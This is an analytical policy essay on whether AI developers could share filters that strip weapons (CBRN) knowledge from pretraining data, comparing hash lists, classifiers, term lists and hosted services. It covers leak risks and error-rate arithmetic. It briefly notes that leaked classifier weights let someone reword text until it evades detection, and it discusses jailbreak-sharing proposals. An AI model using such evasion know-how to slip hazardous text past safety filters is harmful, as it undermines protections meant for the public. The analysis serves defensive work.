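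The share of documents removed in the experiment depended on the text. With the classifier's threshold at 0.5, the same filter removed 0.94 percent of documents in the main stage of training and 2.02 percent in the more scientific final stage. A developer who used it on a dataset with more science, or in another language, couldn't assume it would remove either share. The experiment used English web text, so it provides no evidence about hazardous documents in other languages.

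## What carries over to sharing a weapons-knowledge filter

AI developers already have a channel through which they could exchange hazard filters. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that launched in July 2023, has a mandate to set up secure ways for companies and governments to share information about AI safety. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, every member signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 to share three kinds of information:

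- weaknesses in models, including "jailbreaks", which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards
- threats, such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone develop CBRN weapons

A hazard filter is a defence, so it doesn't obviously belong to any of these. But shared information only has to relate to one of them, and a filter against weapons knowledge relates to CBRN capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum's brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) lists nine purposes for which members may use what they receive. One is developing models safely, and the Forum's example is generating artificial text for further training to fix known safety gaps. Filtering pretraining data would probably qualify too, though the Forum doesn't mention it.

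In its latest progress report, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* (February 2026), the Frontier Model Forum says that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They have also used the agreement to develop test datasets and guidance for dual-use questions about biology and cybersecurity. Most of this concerns how a finished model answers users, and the report doesn't mention pretraining filters.

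Two of the Forum's plans come closer to sharing a hazard filter. In February it said it wanted to share artifacts too sensitive to publish because of their information hazards, and in May it said it wanted to develop, host and distribute a wider range of safety tools. Such a filter would fit both descriptions.

It's hard to judge how well the channel works. The Forum says that sharing has led to concrete improvements at member companies, but it gives no figures for how much they exchange. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found that the details of the agreement's implementation and use were unclear. GIFCT is also secretive, but it publishes how many hashes its members have contributed and under which labels.

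### Where proposals for AI look for a model

Hash lists have already reached AI development, but mostly for their original purpose. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), an audit of an image dataset, suggests that people who compile training data check it against lists from bodies such as NCMEC. The charity Thorn also hashes AI models that people are known to use to generate CSAM, according to *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, a meeting on openness and safety in AI. Hashing suits a model file because it is a fixed item that people copy, but a model altered by further training would need a new hash.

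People who want AI companies to share more about weapons risks have mostly looked to precedents other than hash-sharing databases. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) propose an independent clearinghouse for jailbreaks, modeled on the CERT Coordination Center. Since 1988, CERT has taken reports of software flaws, told the affected companies and coordinated publication once a fix is ready. The AI clearinghouse would also grade each jailbreak on a common scale and securely host datasets that companies could use to train classifiers.

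In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center, where US intelligence agencies and AI companies would exchange classified information about who is seeking weapons and how. Hersman, a former director of the Pentagon agency that counters weapons of mass destruction, models it on the National Counterterrorism Center. One proposed use is to help companies design classifiers.

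GIFCT hasn't proposed a hash list for weapons text either, though it might be expected to favour such lists. Its *Artificial Intelligence Working Group Report* (2025) says terrorists are less likely to use AI to plan a CBRN attack than to plan other attacks, but that the potential impact is higher. It recommends a shared knowledge hub, threat indicators and common test scenarios.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI Chem-Bio AI Model RFI* (2024) contains the proposal closest to a shared filter. The Center asked the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, to develop tools that detect highly sensitive biological data in training datasets. With a government tool, companies would not have to trust a rival's filter.

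Douek comes closest to rejecting the precedent directly when she warns against extending cooperation on CSAM to contested categories, but she was writing about online speech. Hersman, Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't consider hash lists. The comparison in the rest of this section is therefore inferred from how the lists and filters have performed.

### Six things a developer could share

A company with a working filter could pass on any of six things, and they differ a good deal in what they reveal.

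| Shared item | What the recipient learns | What a leak gives away | Does it catch new text? | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints of known documents | Which of its own documents are on the list | The same, to anyone with a similar collection of web pages | No, apart from lightly edited copies | Only if they can see the originals |
| Term list | The terms | A guide to what to search for | Yes, if the text uses the usual terms | Yes, by reading it |
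| Classifier weights | A score for any text it chooses | A search tool for hazardous text | Yes | Partly, by running tests |
| Hosted classifier | Scores for the texts it submits | Little about the hazards, but perhaps the submitted texts | Yes | Partly, if the host allows tests |
| Labelled examples | The hazardous text itself | A ready-made collection | Yes, once someone trains a classifier on them | Only people with permission to read them |
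| Written definition | Where the boundary lies | Little, unless it is very detailed | Yes, once someone builds a detector from it | Yes, by reading it |

Fingerprints of web text would reveal more than fingerprints of abuse images do. Someone who steals a list of image hashes usually doesn't have the images, and hash inversion recovers a rough picture at best. But developers collect much of their training text from the public web, so a thief could download the same pages, fingerprint each one and read those that match. SecureDNA guards against this kind of search with a secret key. A key would stop a thief here too, but a developer who uses the list as intended would still see which of its own documents matched.

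Any detector that works will collect hazardous documents in one place on the recipient's computers. Members of a sharing scheme would need rules on who may open those documents and how soon the recipient must delete them. GIFCT and NCMEC need such rules less, because a platform that finds a match already had the file from a user.

**Term lists** take little compute, and a company can run one without sending its data anywhere. But the best filter terms appear in hazardous documents and hardly anywhere else, so they are also the best search terms for finding those documents. A list of common words like "virus" and "toxin" would be safe to publish but would flag much of the medical literature. O'Brien and colleagues published only a sample of their list.

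**Classifier weights**, the numbers that make up a trained classifier, contain no readable list, but anyone who has them can run the classifier on as much text as they like. An attacker who gets the weights can privately reword a text until it passes. This matters less for filtering pretraining data, because the people who write most web pages aren't trying to get them into a model. It matters more if a company uses the same classifier to check what users ask its finished model, because users do try to evade that check.

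**A hosted classifier** stays on the owner's servers, and other companies send it text to score. The owner can limit the number of requests, notice suspicious ones and correct mistakes for everyone at once. But a company would have to show its training data to the host, who may be a competitor. Capacity is also a problem. If a term list first cleared 92 percent of a billion documents, as in the experiment by O'Brien and colleagues, 80 million would still need a score. Scoring them would take about six months at five requests a second, the default rate Thiel got from PhotoDNA's service. A purpose-built service handling around 1,000 documents a second could do it in a day.

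Labelled examples are the most useful thing to share, because a company could train its own classifier on them and improve it later. They are also the most dangerous, and sending them may be illegal. Hersman points out that export-control and nonproliferation laws bar companies from sharing information that could help spread weapons, with criminal penalties in some cases, so it is safer for a company to stay silent. The securely hosted datasets that Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest would lessen both problems if companies could train classifiers there and take away only the weights.

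Child-safety organisations have a halfway option. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) notes that AI companies may in certain cases extract embeddings, like those Thiel searched in LAION-5B, from CSAM they detect on their platforms, and use them to train detection tools. Developers could share embeddings of weapons documents in the same way. The embeddings would reveal less than the text but probably still something, since perceptual hashes turned out to reveal more than their users had assumed.

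**A written definition** reveals the least, but it may still be useful. The best detector in tests by Chen and colleagues was a large language model with written instructions on what to flag. A company with access to such a model could have it label some of the company's own documents under the shared definition, then use the labels to train a small classifier that needs little compute. Companies would not have to exchange any hazardous text. This might work less well for a small developer, because safeguards on the large model it uses may make that model refuse to discuss the subject.

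SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a candidate for part of the definition. It is a set of test questions that a biosecurity organisation sorted into three groups: questions models should refuse from anyone, 149 dual-use research questions they should answer only for verified researchers, and 144 harmless questions close to the boundary that they should always answer. SecureBio has tried the test on 52 models from ten developers.

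BioTIER concerns questions to a finished model, though, and its middle group, dual-use research, doesn't translate well to pretraining. A developer has to decide whether to train on a document before knowing who will ask the model about it. The developer would have to either delete the dual-use research for everyone or train two versions of the model and give one only to verified scientists.

### An invented example with a billion documents

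Suppose a company has a billion documents, and 10,000 of them are hazardous. Another company offers it a list of fingerprints and a classifier. The fingerprints cover 4,000 of the hazardous documents, which experts have already found. The classifier catches 95 percent of the hazardous documents and wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones.

| | Fingerprints | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous documents removed | 4,000 | 9,500 |
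| Hazardous documents left in | 6,000 | 500 |
| Harmless documents removed | almost none | about 10 million |
| Hazardous share of what it removes | nearly all | about 1 in 1,050 |

The classifier wrongly flags 1 percent of the 999,990,000 harmless documents, so it removes about 10 million of them. More than 99.9 percent of what it removes is harmless, which makes it look useless for identifying hazardous documents.

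It may still be the better tool for cleaning training data. The company loses 1 percent of its text, much less than the 8.4 percent that O'Brien and colleagues deleted with little effect on general test scores. No one loses an account or gets a visit from the police. The company also removes 5,500 more hazardous documents than it would with the fingerprints.

The 10 million would mostly be documents that resemble the hazardous ones, however, not a random 1 percent. If 50 million of the billion documents were about biology and chemistry, and all the mistakes fell among them, the model would lose a fifth of its training text in those subjects. A company that hopes to sell its model to drug researchers would notice. It could raise the classifier's threshold, train on the remaining biology text more than once, or add harmless biology text from other sources.

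Suppose a cloud storage company runs a detector with the same error rates over a billion private files, of which 10,000 are abuse images. It flags about 10 million innocent files. At ten seconds each, reviewing them would take about 28,000 hours, or one working day for 3,500 people, and reviewers would open more than 1,000 innocent people's files for each abuse image they found. If the company skipped the review to save money, it would report millions of innocent customers to NCMEC. Mark's experience in San Francisco shows how hard it can be for a wrongly reported customer to recover an account.

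Companies should therefore set different thresholds for different uses, even with the same classifier. A company that scans accounts should accept many misses to avoid wrongly accusing people, while a developer filtering text should accept deleting a lot of harmless text to avoid misses, as O'Brien and colleagues did by setting their threshold at about 0.01.

Adding fingerprints to a classifier helps little. If the classifier missed listed and unlisted documents equally often, the fingerprints would catch 200 of its 500 misses. The real gain would be smaller, because the classifier's owner has probably trained it on the same 4,000 known documents, so it would seldom miss them. Fingerprints take little compute, but they would mainly help a company without a classifier.

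The example also gives a rough measure of the harm if the classifier leaked. Someone searching the billion documents at random would read about 100,000 for each hazardous one. With the classifier, they would read about 1,050, or fewer with a stricter threshold. That is a real advantage, though a determined person could already get some of it by asking a language model to sort pages or by training a classifier on published papers.

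### Holding and judging the originals

The hash list depends on NCMEC's legal right to keep the files and on companies' duty to report them. AI companies can get hashes from NCMEC, but they would have to work with a hotline or the police to access the original files, according to *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety*. The organisations that lawfully hold the files can't directly test whether an AI model can generate CSAM. A clearinghouse for weapons text should avoid that gap by having the authority to train and test detectors as well as to store documents.

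A weapons clearinghouse would start with a simpler legal position in one respect, since much of the relevant text is lawful to own. But it would have more trouble getting material, because nobody has to report a dangerous chemistry page found in training data. The Frontier Model Forum also warns in its May brief that companies will share less if joining a scheme exposes them to reporting duties. The Forum itself takes no part in mandatory incident reporting, according to its slides for a US government workshop that month.

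Some of the most useful knowledge is classified. Government specialists know which published details matter to a weapons programme, but their reasons may be secret. Hersman expects that only a small core of US citizens with security clearances could handle such material, and she recommends "tear line" reports, which give companies a less secret version of a finding. A classifier might serve as a tear line if cleared experts labelled the examples and companies received only the scores. Companies would then have to accept judgements that nobody could explain to them, and civil society groups made the same complaint about GIFCT's database.

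Experts would also have to replace the moderators who do most of the judging for other lists. A general content reviewer can recognise an execution video in seconds but can't tell whether a laboratory method is standard textbook material or fills a gap for someone building a weapon. If two specialists each spent ten minutes on each of the 10,000 hazardous documents in the example, the review would take about 3,300 hours in total, or nearly two years of one person's work. That is manageable, but nobody could review the 10 million harmless documents this way. The resulting collection of hazardous documents would also be a target for theft by intelligence services.

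Of all the institutions here, expert verification depends most on agreement about what is forbidden. NCMEC's three reviewers apply a definition from federal law. GIFCT has no such law and started with the UN's list of groups. Weapons knowledge falls between these two cases. Almost all governments reject biological and chemical weapons, and export rules name particular agents and equipment, so there is broad agreement on the danger but much less on which texts contribute to it. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team at Google DeepMind investigates suspicious use of its models, told reporters that the information used to create a bioweapon is also used to create an antidote or vaccine, according to OODA Loop.

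Companies might agree only on the clear cases, such as removing step-by-step instructions for producing a known warfare agent and keeping introductory microbiology, and leave the cases in between unsettled. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* takes a similar approach to test results, separating what companies should publish from what they should share only with trusted experts or keep private. A narrow list of clearly dangerous material would be easy to agree on and defend, but removing it may also have the least effect, because filtering seems to work better on whole fields than on narrow topics.

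Work on cyber security gives some hope that rival companies can agree on a severity scale. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Anthropic worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to grade the severity of cyber jailbreaks, after the US government intervened over one of Anthropic's models. They also complain that companies' own grades differ so much that one company's most serious flaw might seem minor to another. Labels for hazardous documents would probably vary in the same way if each company labelled its own.

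### Checking and correcting a shared filter

Concentrix could audit NCMEC's list item by item because a hash list consists of separate entries. An auditor could do the same with fingerprints of weapons documents if the clearinghouse kept the originals. A classifier has no entries to check, so the auditor has to test its behavior.

An auditor can easily check what a classifier wrongly removes by reading 1,000 of the deleted documents, chosen at random. In the example, about one would be hazardous, and the rest would show which subjects the model was losing. Biologists without security clearance could do most of this, and a summary of the results would be safe to publish.

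Checking what the filter misses is much harder. The classifier in the example leaves in about 990 million documents, of which 500 are hazardous, or one in two million. An auditor who read 10,000 of them would almost certainly find no hazardous ones, and would probably find none even if there were 5,000. The 95 percent recall figure must therefore come from a test collection assembled from the kinds of documents people already know how to find. A shared filter could score well on that test and still miss an unfamiliar kind of document, such as patents in another language. Comparing models trained with and without the filter is a better check, but it costs far more.

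An audit also needs an agreed definition. Without one, auditors can report that two reviewers disagree about a document, but not which one is right.

Feedback is weaker evidence than an audit, but it takes less work and doesn't need full agreement. Only about 2 percent of GIFCT's hashes have any feedback, which suggests that members won't volunteer it. A scheme for AI filters could collect it automatically. Two companies that filter the same public web pages could compare the addresses of pages on which their filters disagree, and experts could examine those pages first instead of choosing pages at random. The resulting list would include the addresses of hazardous pages, as Thiel feared with LAION-5B, so only the clearinghouse should see it.

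Correcting a filter's mistakes works differently in AI training than on a platform. Meta could restore the wrongly deleted copies of the police cartoon. If a hazard filter wrongly deletes a vaccine study, correcting the filter doesn't change models that the company has already trained, but the company can add the study to a later round of training. The filtered models in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment could learn the missing biology when given enough of it. Removing what a model learned from a hazardous document that the filter missed is much harder, because unlearning methods fail so easily. This is another reason for a developer to set a strict threshold, and for the scheme to tell members promptly about documents it later finds it should have caught.

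### Who joins and who decides

The companies in the Frontier Model Forum may have the least need for a shared filter. They have staff who can build one, and the Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) reports that developers have committed to researching safeguards as well as sharing them. GIFCT's working group found that small companies often lack the resources for such measures and that few take part in joint ones. A small company that releases open-weight models has the strongest reason to filter, because it can't add effective safeguards after release.

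Each new member is also another possible source of leaks. Microsoft manages this risk for PhotoDNA by screening applicants, and the Forum plans to extend its agreement to other frontier companies first. A sensible rule would restrict the more sensitive items to fewer recipients. Anyone could have the written definition, known developers could use the hosted classifier, and a few vetted teams could work with labelled examples on the clearinghouse's own machines. Export law might still limit companies in some countries to the definition. These rules require agreement on who is trustworthy, but not on which texts are hazardous.

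GIFCT's members don't have to agree on what terrorism is, because each decides what to do about a match. This arrangement would suit a classifier even better than a hash list, because a classifier returns a score. One company could remove everything that scored above 0.01 while another removed only what scored above 0.5. Separate scores for biology, chemistry and nuclear physics would let a company filter one subject and keep the others.

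The drawback is uneven protection. When a platform ignores GIFCT's hashes, propaganda spreads there but remains harder to find elsewhere. If one developer ignores the hazard filter and releases a capable open-weight model, anyone who wants weapons advice can download it, and other companies' precautions will make little difference. GIFCT's working group similarly warns that terrorism risks persist while some models, including open-source ones, lack safeguards.

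### Shared blind spots

If every company used the same filter, every model would have the same gaps. The usual objection is that someone who found one gap could then exploit it in every model. OpenAI already took this risk on a small scale when it reused GPT-4o's filters for *gpt-oss*.

Separate filters can protect less well than a shared one against an attacker who can use several companies' models. Suppose five companies each filter the same 10,000 hazardous documents with a different classifier that misses 5 percent, and the misses are unrelated. Each model is trained on 500 of the documents, but the five models together are trained on about 2,260. If the companies shared one classifier with the same miss rate, all five models would be trained on the same 500.

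For harmless text, sharing a filter has the opposite effect. Separate filters would delete different documents by mistake, so a scientist who found that one model lacked knowledge of her subject could try another. With a shared filter, the same 10 million documents would be missing from all five models, and switching would not help her. Douek's objection to content cartels applies to knowledge in the same way.

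Neither calculation is realistic, since filters built on similar examples will tend to miss and delete similar documents. The stronger argument for keeping several filters is that their disagreements expose mistakes. Companies could share a definition and test collections, build their own classifiers, and use the disagreements to improve every classifier.

### Rivalry and competition law

AI companies compete to sell models to scientists. According to OODA Loop, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all hope that their systems will speed up drug discovery. A company that filters strictly may do worse in this market than one that filters lightly. A common standard would reduce that disadvantage, but rivals might suspect that the leaders had designed it to suit themselves. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, has argued that the leading companies' calls for stricter safety could help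 them keep their lead by letting them set the rules for others, according to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026), a Greek news report. A strict filtering standard could subtly favor a large company over smaller rivals if the large company had removed some biology from its training data but could restore it for paying laboratories.

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that it was discussing a joint standards body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that the companies were modelling it on FINRA, through which the American securities industry regulates its own brokers. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*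 reported that they hoped to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight. Such a body could adopt a written definition of hazardous text, but with three market leaders in charge, it would start with the same weakness as GIFCT, whose founders hold permanent seats on its board.

American competition law limits what rivals may agree among themselves. Lawyers have warned that coordination between the large AI companies could count as restricting output, InfoCom reports. According to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*, Anthropic proposed a limited government waiver for safety work, while OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the three companies didn't need one. The Frontier Model Forum says its agreement complies with competition law, and the narrow list of permitted uses presumably helps.

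Hersman cites a 2014 statement by the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission as a precedent for well-designed information sharing between companies. She suggests that companies lower the risk further by pooling anonymised data inside an independent body instead of passing it to one another. A hosted classifier at a clearinghouse would work similarly.

The legal risk probably depends on what companies promise each other as well as what they exchange. If a clearinghouse publishes a definition and lets each company decide whether to use it, it doesn't seem to restrict anyone's output. If the largest companies promise each other not to train on certain biology papers, customers in drug research could plausibly complain that the companies had agreed to sell them a worse product. The companies could defend the agreement on safety grounds, but they would have to do so in court.
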